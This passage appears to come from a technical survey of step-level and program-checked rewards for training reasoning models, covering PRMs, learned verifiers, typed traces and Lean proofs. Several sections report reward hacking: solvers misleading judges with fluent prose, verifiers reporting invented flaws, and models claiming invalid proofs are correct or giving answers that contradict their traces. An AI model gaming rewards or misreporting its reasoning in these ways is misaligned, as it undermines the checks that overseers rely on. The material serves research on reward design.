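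The quality of the judge still matters. Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded any valid, new action that had an effect. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in only 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO without step rewards and 72.1% with the judge. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large.

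Even accurate scores can train an agent to behave badly. Untrained agents on WebShop usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Rewarding actions by these scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less. To address this, Fan and colleagues compared each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases. They note that their credit is not potential-based shaping and can change the agent's final behavior.

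The judge's scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run. On ALFWorld, agents trained with the judge finished their tasks sooner, so the whole run took less time than with GRPO or GiGPO, and the gains there hold at equal running time. However, the judge is a closed model, and the comparison can't include the computation used to build it. The experiments also covered only one small solver.

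### Keeping the answer in charge

In mathematics, a PRM may give a wrong solution a high score because most of its steps are plausible. *VeriGate* describes the challenge as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of answer checks. To do this, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) subtracts the average PRM score of a group's wrong solutions from the score of each one. Right solutions keep their full scores. The PRM can then rank wrong solutions against each other, but it can't reward them as a group.

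In one example, the solver had to maximize an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, when the true maximum is about 0.81. The solution was fluent and consistent, and scored 0.736. The wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, and subtracting that average reduced its bonus to 0.093.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, this method reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%, lower than without a PRM.

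The method sampled 8 solutions per problem, while the outcome-only baseline sampled 16. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the PRM, which has 7 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the solver. By a rough count of arithmetic operations, scoring a token with the PRM takes about as much computation as generating the token and training on it. The two methods therefore probably used similar amounts of computation, which removes most of the claimed saving from sampling fewer solutions.

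### Do the gains survive a stronger baseline?

The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the outcome-only baseline. Cheng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model on answer checks alone, and their results can be compared with those of Rezaei Ravari and colleagues.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
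| Outcome only (Rezaei Ravari and colleagues) | 69.7% | 52.0% | 8.7% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| Outcome and process (Rezaei Ravari and colleagues) | 74.9% | 59.0% | 12.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |
| Outcome only (Cheng and colleagues) | 74.2% | 55.0% | 10.0% | 27.9% | 36.0% |

The second outcome-only run nearly matches the process rewards on MATH-500 and beats them on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The teams used different training problems and length limits, and Cheng and colleagues reported their best checkpoint, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the choice of baseline matters about as much as the process reward.

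The advantage is also less consistent with a larger solver. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter solver, process rewards gave the best results on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, but an outcome-only baseline did better on both years of AIME and on AMC 2023, where it scored 66.0% compared with 57.0% for process rewards.

Rahman and colleagues report a more consistent gain once they had fixed the format problem. Their best judge explained its verdict on each step, and a solver trained on its final verdicts averaged 47.4% across six benchmarks, against 43.9% for one trained on answer checks. The result is more impressive because the judge had no access to the answers. But the judge was twice the size of the solver and had learned from the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model, so it brought in knowledge that the baseline lacked. Training with a judge that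 marked steps without explaining them did no better than training on answer checks, and did slightly worse, at about 40% to 41%, when the team averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

The 47.4% result isn't evidence for rewarding steps separately either, because every token in a solution received the same advantage. The rule that reinforced only correct steps in successful solutions and discouraged only incorrect steps in unsuccessful ones did use the step verdicts. It scored higher on three of the benchmarks, averaging 44.0% instead of 41.1%, but it also led to padding when there was no penalty on the number of steps.

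None of these mathematics experiments gives the outcome-only solver extra resources equal to all those used to build and run the judge. A fair test would use those resources for more sampled solutions, longer training or better tuning. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that learned step rewards beat answer checks in mathematics remains weak.

### Proofs that have no answer to check

The case for a learned judge is stronger when there is no short answer to check. DeepSeek returned to the idea for mathematical proofs later in 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a verifier to list the issues in a proof and score the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier judges the reasoning but doesn't reward each step separately.

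The team first trained the verifier to match scores from mathematical experts. The verifier could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the flaws it reported did not exist. To fix this, the team trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check that the reported problems were real and justified the score. After the team included the meta-verifier's assessment in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

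The solver writes a proof and then assesses it. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis)

Suppose the proof deserves a score of 0. The solver earns 0.24 if it admits this and explains the flaws well, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the solver does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

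As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find, so the team kept retraining the verifier. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and further checks tested whether the problems they reported were real. If the checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely. DeepSeek had avoided PRMs in DeepSeek-R1 partly because retraining them takes extra resources, but it chose to retrain the verifier here.

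The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts, not the model's own verifier, graded these proofs. The results depended on an extensive search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

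Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and claim they are correct. Their results show that a learned judge can support training at this level if developers keep updating it. But it is unclear how much of the performance comes from rewarding rigor, because the experiments compare the new model with other companies' systems, not with the same base model trained only on answers and given the same search budget.

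## How can steps be written so that a program can check them?

If each step has a fixed form, such as a named quantity with its formula, inputs and units, a program can parse and test it. A learned judge can assess free-form prose, but a solver can learn to write prose that misleads the judge. In May 2026, Nwadike and colleagues urged researchers to move from free-form explanations to structured steps. Depending on the subject, a program could then recompute the arithmetic, test a puzzle solution against its constraints, check a formal proof or replay the tool calls in an agent's log.

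### The parts of a checking system

Any system of this kind needs four things:

- a schema, which lists the types of claim a step can make and the information each must include
- a way to extract claims from what the model writes
- a test for each type of claim
- a rule for claims that no test covers

The schema limits which errors the system can find. One that records only equations, for instance, can't expose the shelf trace.

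The solver can write its steps directly in the schema, but this may make it worse at solving the problem. It can instead write prose that another model translates into the schema, though the translation may change the meaning of a step.

Systems differ most in how they treat claims they can't test. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates prose into logic and fails the whole trace if any step can't be translated. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) leaves such steps out and accepts the trace if enough of the others pass. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) sends them to a language model. Failing the trace discards a lot of sound reasoning, and leaving steps out lets errors through. Using a language model means relying on a learned judge again, though for a much narrower question.

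### Ana's change as a set of records

Here is the valid trace of Ana's problem, rewritten so that every quantity has a name, a unit and a source.

| Name | Source | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| pens | problem | 4 | pens |
| pen_price | problem | 3 | money per pen |
| notebook_price | problem | 5 | money |
| shelves | problem | 5 | shelves |
| paid | problem | 20 | money |
| pens_cost | pens × pen_price | 12 | money |
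| bill | pens_cost + notebook_price | 17 | money |
| change | paid − bill | 3 | money |

To check the bill, the program confirms that the bill's two inputs appear earlier in the table. It finds 12 and 5, both in money, adds them and gets the stated 17, so the step passes. In the shelf trace, the formula would be pens_cost + shelves. The program would reject it because the two inputs have different units, even though the sum is still 17.

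In the cancelling trace, the program computes 12 for pens_cost where the trace states 14. Whether it reports a second error depends on which value it is designed to use next. If it uses the stated 14, it gets 19 for the bill instead of the stated 17 and reports the error. If it uses the correct 12, it gets 17 and the step passes.

The trace that subtracts the notebook's price instead of adding it still passes all these tests. Catching this error requires a constraint, such as requiring the bill to be at least the cost of the pens. A person or model has to think of that constraint in advance.

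Nwadike and colleagues propose two measures for a set of checked traces. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that pass, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step passes. For the three original traces of Ana's problem, an arithmetic test gives rates of 78% and 67%. Adding the unit test lowers them to 67% and 33% for the same traces. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same checker, which is one reason Nwadike and colleagues want every reasoning benchmark to include a checker.

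### What a pass guarantees

| Format | How the check works | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic claims | A program recomputes each equation | The equations are true |
| Executable code | A program runs the code | The answer is what the code computes |
| Typed steps | A program compares each input's type and unit with the rules for the operation | No step combines incompatible quantities |
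| Numbered deductions | A language model judges each step against the premises it cites | Nothing for certain |
| Logical formulas | A solver tests whether each formula follows from earlier ones | The conclusion follows from the listed premises |
| Proof-assistant commands | A proof assistant checks the whole proof | The formal statement follows from the system's axioms and definitions |

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to make prose checkable in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their format, called Natural Program, the model numbers the facts in the problem and its own reasoning steps, and each step cites the facts and earlier steps it uses. They kept natural language because ordinary code can't easily express "for all" statements or words such as "likely". To check a step, they showed ChatGPT only that step and the premises it cites.

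On a test set with equal numbers of valid and faulty traces, ChatGPT was 52% accurate when it judged whole traces, because it accepted nearly all of them and caught only 7% of the faulty ones. When it judged Natural Program traces step by step, its accuracy rose to 69% and it caught 54% of the faulty traces. With all the premises instead of just the cited ones, its accuracy was only 57%. Writing steps that cite their premises can therefore help even when a model does the judging, because irrelevant premises that might distract it can be left out.

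Discarding traces that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because some of the discarded traces had reached the right answer. In one such trace, the solver correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the premise containing 0.35.

Typed steps are closer to a real program check. Perrier starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a proof that P implies Q corresponds to a program that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. Checking the proof then means checking that the program's types fit together. In Perrier's much simpler system, GPT-5 writes a solution as a list of typed operations, and a program links them into a graph. The program checks that each operation has suitable inputs and that a path runs from the problem's facts to the answer. A strict version also requires consistent numbers and valid units in at least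 80% of the arithmetic operations.

The system samples three solutions per problem, takes a vote among those that pass the check, and gives no answer if none do. On 199 problems from GSM8K, it got 69.8% right with a relaxed version of the check and 54.3% with the strict one. The paper's baseline is GPT-5 giving only answers, which got 19.6%, but GPT-4 had reached about 92% on GSM8K by 2023. The experiment therefore doesn't show that typing works better than an ordinary trace.

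The results are more encouraging as a test of the checker. At least one solution passed the relaxed check on 140 problems, and the paper's figures imply that the system answered 139 of them correctly. With the strict check, it answered 108 of 112 correctly. Most of the lost accuracy came from problems the system left unanswered. A solution that passes the relaxed check is likely to have the right answer, but its steps may still be invalid. The relaxed check ignores units and requires only 30% of the operations to have suitable inputs, so the shelf trace would pass it.

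Logical formulas can express general rules as well as calculations. In VeriCoT, a language model writes each step as a formula, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. In the paper's example, one step is that Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the language model adds the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The solver can then confirm the step. If no suitable premise makes a step follow, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

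Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq apply the Curry–Howard correspondence in full. The theorem is a type, the proof is a program of that type, and the software accepts the proof only if the types match. This guarantee is the strongest in the table, and it has made Lean attractive as a source of training rewards. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may misrepresent the original problem.

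### How VeryTrace works

VeryTrace combines program checks with judgments by a language model, so it can handle traces that are only partly formal. It begins with an ordinary written trace and converts it in two stages. In the first, a model lists the problem's initial facts, assumptions and constraints. It reads only the problem, because if it also saw the trace, it might leave out a constraint that the trace violates. Some constraints must hold throughout, such as a robot never entering a forbidden cell, and others only at the end, such as the robot reaching its target.

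A second model then translates the trace into changes to a state, which is a list of variables and their current values. Each step also makes a claim and cites the facts or earlier steps it depends on. There are four types of step:

- *Compute* steps contain a formula and the new values it should produce.
- *Assume* steps bring in something from the problem's context.
- *Deduce* steps apply a rule of inference, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". When no specific rule fits, the translator can use a general one called direct deduction.
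- *Conclude* steps give the answer.

Suppose a robot at (3, 4) faces west and moves forward. The translator can record this as a deduction that changes the position to (2, 4). A language model judges whether moving forward has that effect, and a program then tests whether (2, 4) is a forbidden cell.

| What VeryTrace checks | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| Each step has the required fields and cites only earlier steps | Program |
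| Computed values match their formulas | Program, where the formula is executable |
| Every state satisfies the constraints | Program for constraints written as formulas, language model for the rest |
| Assumptions fit the problem and deductions follow | Language model |
| The conclusion follows from the earlier claims | Language model |

VeryTrace checks a trace only after the solver has finished writing it, unlike systems that interrupt the solver partway through. If the trace fails any check, VeryTrace sends the solver the failed step and the reason it failed, and the solver tries again, for up to five rounds.

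The team tested VeryTrace on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, on 300 tasks in which a robot has to cross a grid, and on puzzles about how two people in a story are related. The table shows the results with the same 80-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model solving, translating and judging. In Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method, the model writes questions to check its own draft.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Planning | Kinship |
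|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Natural Program | 83.3% | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| VeryTrace, with a language model replacing the program's constraint and computation checks | 83.3% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The improvement on AIME, from 25 problems to 27, could easily be chance. The planning result is much stronger, but most of the gain comes from structured steps, specific error reports and repeated attempts rather than from the program checks. When a language model did the constraint and computation checks instead, planning accuracy was still 86.7%, compared with 90.3% for the full system in the same experiment. The program checks added 5 to 7 percentage points in the larger grids but made almost no difference in the small ones. Zhong and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal computation,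 so some of VeryTrace's advantage may come from its extra model calls.

On AIME, the weaker solvers improved more. Llama 3.3, for instance, went from solving one problem to solving eight. But the Qwen model did the translating and judging, and it could solve 25 of the problems by itself, so its error reports may have helped Llama do more than find mistakes.

On the kinship puzzles, programs performed fewer than 3% of the computation checks and fewer than 1% of the constraint checks, so a pass there mostly means that a language model approved the steps. These puzzles were also the only task on which VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification.

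When used to check existing solutions, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. A program that recomputes sums makes almost no mistakes, so most of these errors probably came from the translation or the language model's judgments.

### A translation can misstate the prose

A program checks the translation of a step, so a mistranslated step can pass when the original is wrong or fail when the original is right. In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The solution correctly reaches a total of $940, but GPT-5 labeled the 60 as a count instead of an amount of money, so the strict check rejected the solution. The method was sound and only the label was wrong, although Perrier presents this as the unit check catching invalid reasoning.

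Translating text into formulas can also lose part of the meaning. The *VeriCoT* paper states that the solver would have found a contradiction if the trace had included the claim that Charlie was at most 15. But the premise is only that he is at most 18, and both can be true. The solver could report that the claim doesn't follow, but it would also need a minimum age to find a contradiction, and the translation left that out.

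Supplying missing premises is also risky because a false premise can make a bad step pass. VeriCoT still needs them, since its pass rate on a set of logic puzzles falls from 45.2% to 3.3% when it adds none. A second language model can review the added premises, and on tax-law questions it found 84% of the common-sense ones acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method proves only that the formulas follow from the premises, not that the premises or the original prose are correct.

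To keep false assumptions in the trace out of the problem's context, VeryTrace extracts that context before the translator sees the trace. This solved one more AIME problem than translating in a single stage and raised planning accuracy from 88.4% to 94.7% on a smaller test, but it slightly lowered accuracy on the kinship puzzles. The protection is incomplete because the translator is instructed to add any new assumptions it finds in the trace, so a false assumption can still become part of the context that the trace has to agree with.

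It's hard to measure how often translations go wrong. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate the faithfulness of 400 translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. On the paper's scale, a typical translation was mostly faithful with minor omissions. The two averages are so close that the rating is a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

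If a step misreads the problem, even a perfect translation of it will keep the mistake. Ling and colleagues describe a question about how many pennies a girl has, where ChatGPT converted her ten quarters into 250 pennies. The arithmetic was right and the units were consistent, but the question was about the coins, not their value, and the check didn't catch the mistake.

### A true step can be irrelevant

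A trace of Ana's problem could add that two such shops would have 10 shelves. This statement is true and passes every test, but it is irrelevant to her change. With declared inputs, a program can easily detect such steps by starting at the answer, following the inputs backward and marking every step it never reaches. Perrier's path test uses the same links but requires only that some path connects the facts to the answer, so a trace can pass with any number of irrelevant steps.

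A step that adds zero to the bill can be on the path without being useful. A path can also be complete when the method is wrong, as in the trace that subtracts the notebook's price, which leads from the facts to the wrong answer.

### Much reasoning fits no schema

Once a test is accurate, covering more of the model's errors matters more than improving the test's accuracy. Suppose 60% of a model's errors fall in steps that a program can test, and the test catches 95% of those. The program then catches 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of all errors. A perfect test would raise this only to 60%, whereas extending the original test to cover 80% of the errors would raise it to 76%.

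The coverage of program checks has to be measured by the share of errors they catch rather than the share of steps they check. Programs performed 81% of VeryTrace's computation checks on AIME, but a model that rarely miscalculates will make most of its mistakes elsewhere, such as in choosing what to compute. Among the science and logic errors that Sun and colleagues labeled, a calculator that caught 95% of the miscalculations would find only about 8% of all errors.

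*VeriCoT* shows what happens when a system insists on checking everything.

| Questions | Right answers | Traces that pass | Right answers among passing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Passing traces were more likely to have right answers, but only by about three percentage points on the biomedical questions. In tax law, about five out of six right answers had a trace that failed. Some of these traces may really have been unsound, and Feng and colleagues found that unsupported claims were the most common reason for failure. Even in grade-school arithmetic, Perrier found that only 40 to 60% of correct solutions could be typed completely.

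Defenders of the approach can reply that partial checking is still useful, as long as the system reports which steps it tested. Zhong and colleagues also plan to add more rules of inference and to pass more deductions to solvers and proof assistants. This should help with subjects that have precise rules, but it will help less with claims such as "this witness is probably reliable", where the judgment itself is the hard part.

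### A rigid format may cost ability

A solver that writes its steps directly in the schema avoids translation errors, but it has to reason and follow the format at the same time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy with four common formats, including JSON. Just asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of six open-weight models by between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. Three of the four closed models tested lost no accuracy on average.

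Software can enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format caused most of the loss of accuracy that many researchers had blamed on this blocking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also attribute most of the apparent loss to differences in prompts and output formats, and found that constraining the reasoning itself can improve accuracy. But enforcement can still reduce accuracy sharply. When Lee and colleagues forced one small OpenAI model to follow an XML format, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points, because it often filled the answer field with a remark about how to proceed.

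These formats mostly put ordinary prose inside labeled fields. A schema that governs every step is harder for the solver to follow, so it could lower accuracy more. In Perrier's experiment, accuracy was 48.9% when the software strictly enforced the format of each step and 69.8% when it only encouraged that format.

The usual remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it writes anything structured. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that performance recovered whenever free reasoning came first, and that models with spare capacity lost no performance even without it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, writing a free answer and reformatting it in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. When steps must be checked, though, this brings back the translation problem. The program checks only the rewritten steps, and the model may have corrected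 or hidden a mistake while rewriting them.

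## Does rewarding program-checked steps in training improve final answers?

In 2026, several teams added rewards for program-checked steps to reinforcement learning and compared the results with training on answers alone. The traces usually improved a great deal on whatever the program tested. The effect on final answers ranged from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of ten, and most gains were under three points.

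### Better traces, almost the same answers

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call their method verifiable process supervision. They first fine-tune the solver on synthetic traces with a fixed layout, so that a program can find each claim by its place in the text. They then run GRPO with the reward

R = R_format + R_answer + λ Σₖ wₖrₖ

Each *r*ₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, and λ, which the team set to 1, balances the steps against the answer. The weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and shift during training toward the claims that the solver still gets wrong. The method keeps a running average μₖ of each score and sets

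wₖ = exp((1 − μₖ) / T) / Σⱼ exp((1 − μⱼ) / T)

With *T* = 1 and running averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. A minimum weight keeps any claim from dropping out of training entirely.

The main test was chess. The solver discusses several moves. For each, it states whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and how likely the solver is to win. A program checks these claims against the rules of chess and stored analysis from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A stated win rate earns full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's, and the score falls steadily to 0 at an error of 10 points. Another score measures whether the solver plays the move it gave the highest win rate. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

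| | Fine-tuning only | Then outcome rewards | Then outcome and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Elo rating (playing strength) | 1160 | 1670 | 1706 |
| Plays the move it rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Average error in win rates | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Captures described correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Checks described correctly | 65.1% | 93.6% | 98.8% |

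Outcome-only training more than doubled the solver's accuracy but made most of the trace measures worse. Adding step rewards did not change that accuracy, and it made the traces better than they had been before outcome-only training. Three other solvers showed the same pattern. The two kinds of training differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy for each, but the solver played its own highest-rated move in at least 96% of positions with step rewards and in 0% to 31% without them.

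Some of that collapse comes from missing claims rather than false ones. The evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and the 4-billion-parameter solver averaged exactly that after outcome-only training, so it had almost stopped stating win rates. Outcome-only training rewards only the solver's moves, so it doesn't encourage the solver to keep stating them. Omitting win rates makes the trace less informative, which is a different fault from self-contradiction.

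Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter solver. Here the program tested whether each written equation was true and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

| Training | Right answers | True equations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

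The last two rows differ by about four right answers out of 1,319 test problems. According to the paper's abstract, outcome-only training degraded the arithmetic, but in this experiment the share of true equations rose slightly. It fell only in a second experiment with the base version of the model, from 66.9% to 61.8%. In both experiments, the final answer matched the trace less often after outcome-only training. In the main experiment, 76.0% of answers were right but only 62.1% matched the trace, so on at least 13.9% of the problems the solver gave a right answer that did not match its trace.

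These trace measures use the same checks as the reward, so they show that the solver learned what it was rewarded for. Three language models also rated the chess traces from 1 to 5, which provides some independent evidence. When the 8-billion-parameter solvers were equally accurate, their traces averaged 3.4 with step rewards and 2.6 with outcome rewards alone. However, the outcome-only solver in this comparison hadn't learned the fixed layout, and the largest differences were in clarity and completeness, which that layout favors. Relevance, which depends on whether the solver analyzes sensible moves using features of the position, rose only from 2.5 to 2.9.

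### A prover for each logical step

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) used a stricter check on logic puzzles. In its method, PRoSFI, a 7-billion-parameter solver reasons in prose and then lists its steps in a structured format. Each step states a conclusion as a logical formula, the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and the rule it applies. A prover then tests whether the conclusion follows from the cited formulas. The solver doesn't have to write proofs, which models of this size do badly.

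| Result | PRoSFI reward | Outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every step passes | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, some step fails | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 |

GRPO receives only this one number per solution, which doesn't identify the step that failed. PRoSFI changes which solutions count as good, but not how credit is assigned within a solution.

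On the hard problems of ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic questions, the share of right answers rose from 91.3% with outcome rewards to 93.0% with PRoSFI. The test had 64 problems, which the solver attempted 16 times each, so this gain equals about one problem. The share of solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 22.0% to 76.1%.

The questions help explain the low soundness after outcome-only training. The team had removed those with the answer "uncertain", leaving only true and false, and the untrained solver was right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Checking only the final answer on such questions rewards plausible shortcuts. In one case, the outcome-trained solver established that a character was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. It then concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which the premises didn't support.

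PRoSFI's advantage in right answers was larger on problems harder than those in training. On an extra set of 128 such problems, it raised right answers from 87.0% to 91.9% and soundness from 11.9% to 56.1%. The team also trained solvers on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With two characters, PRoSFI and outcome-only training both gave more than 99% right answers. With eight, one more than in any training puzzle, PRoSFI gave 97.4% and outcome-only training 94.3%. This fits the idea that a valid method keeps working on new problems where a shortcut fails. But the easy puzzles left almost no room for improvement, so we can't tell whether PRoSFI would have helped there too.

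The soundness figures come from a language model's judgments, not the prover's. Chen and colleagues checked the model's verdicts on ten solutions from each method and found them accurate, if slightly strict. Five of the ten PRoSFI solutions in that sample still contained an invalid deduction. A solution can pass the prover's check and have a flaw in its prose, because the prover checks only the structured list.

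The team also tried having the solver write Lean proofs directly. Only 13.8% of its solutions to the hard problems earned the full reward, and those that compiled often relied on a single automatic command that had little to do with the prose. The paper describes this approach as worse than outcome-only training for both answers and soundness, but its results show that only on the extra problems. On the hard set, the approach scored higher than outcome-only training on both measures, with 92.3% for answers and 33.1% for soundness.

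### When the answer is itself a proof

When a solver writes a whole proof in Lean, checking the proof also checks every step, so step rewards can add only information about where a failed proof went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) tested whether that information helps.

A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. When a proof fails, Lean reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun treat the first failing tactic and everything after it as wrong, even if Lean reports no error in a later tactic, because the later tactics build on an invalid step. They call this first-error propagation. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1.

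The method subtracts the group's average outcome from each tactic's score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the command, such as "intro" or "apply", which determines the kind of step. If one of four attempts at a theorem succeeds, the average outcome is 0.25, and the advantages are as follows.

| Token | From the outcome | From the tactic | Total |
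|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| First token of a tactic before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of the failing tactic or a later one | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

Information about where the proof failed makes a difference of only 0.05. Training still discourages the sound tactics in a failed proof, and it discourages their first tokens more than it would without step rewards. Most of the signal that step rewards add repeats the proof's outcome at the start of each tactic.

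Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems each and tested them on MiniF2F, which includes competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The table shows how often Lean accepted at least one of 64 attempts.

| | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| With outcome rewards | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| With tactic rewards | 56.8% | 17.9% |
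| With both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before this training | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| With outcome rewards | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| With both | 57.8% | 18.5% |

With 64 attempts per theorem, outcome rewards raise STP-Lean's score on MiniF2F by 1.2 points, from 56.7% to 57.9%. Tactic rewards add another 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 theorems. With 32 attempts, tactic rewards add 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. The gains are small, but nearly all the changes are improvements, and tactic rewards require almost no extra computation because Lean has to check every proof anyway.

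On MiniF2F, extra weight on the choice of command seems to matter more than knowing which command failed. When the team gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score, which removes all information about the error's location, STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts and did slightly better than the full method with 32. On ProofNet, however, it lost about one point at both settings. Spreading the tactic's advantage over all its tokens lowered the MiniF2F result from 59.2% to 57.8%, about the same as outcome rewards alone.

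### Rewards that compare steps with a reference

A program can also check a step by comparing it with a stored one. This is easy to automate, but the stored steps give the solver information that an answer check does not.

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applied this to reviews of medical trials. Before reviewers combine the results of several trials, they judge how far flaws in each trial could have biased its results. For each type of bias, official guidelines set out a series of questions, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and a decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. The solver earns separate rewards for choosing the right question at each step, for answering it correctly and for reaching the right final rating.

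The comparison is mechanical, but the reference answers to the questions came from a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, so any mistakes it made became mistakes in the reward. Because the reference answers are fixed, though, the solver can't exploit them with persuasive wording, as it could with a judge that reads each new solution.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter solver trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose solutions are all right or all wrong.

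| Test set | GRPO, outcome only | GRPO with steps | DAPO, outcome only | DAPO with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 81.5% | 87.9% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | 63.1% | 65.2% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| RoBBR, other reviews | 56.8% | 60.7% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Step rewards helped in all six comparisons. The gain was largest on CochraneForest, whose companion dataset supplied most of the training examples. The gain was also two to four times as large with GRPO as with DAPO, so a single figure such as 6.4 points is a poor guide to how much step rewards help in general. Pronesti and colleagues report that, with step rewards, the final ratings also followed more closely from the solver's own answers to the questions.

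There is reason to expect better answers here because the decision tree determines the rating. A solver that answers every question correctly only has to apply the tree. In chess, a solver can describe every capture correctly and still not know which move is best.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* reports the largest gain. It trains a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K problems with different mixtures of an answer check and a process reward. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match the calculations in a written reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

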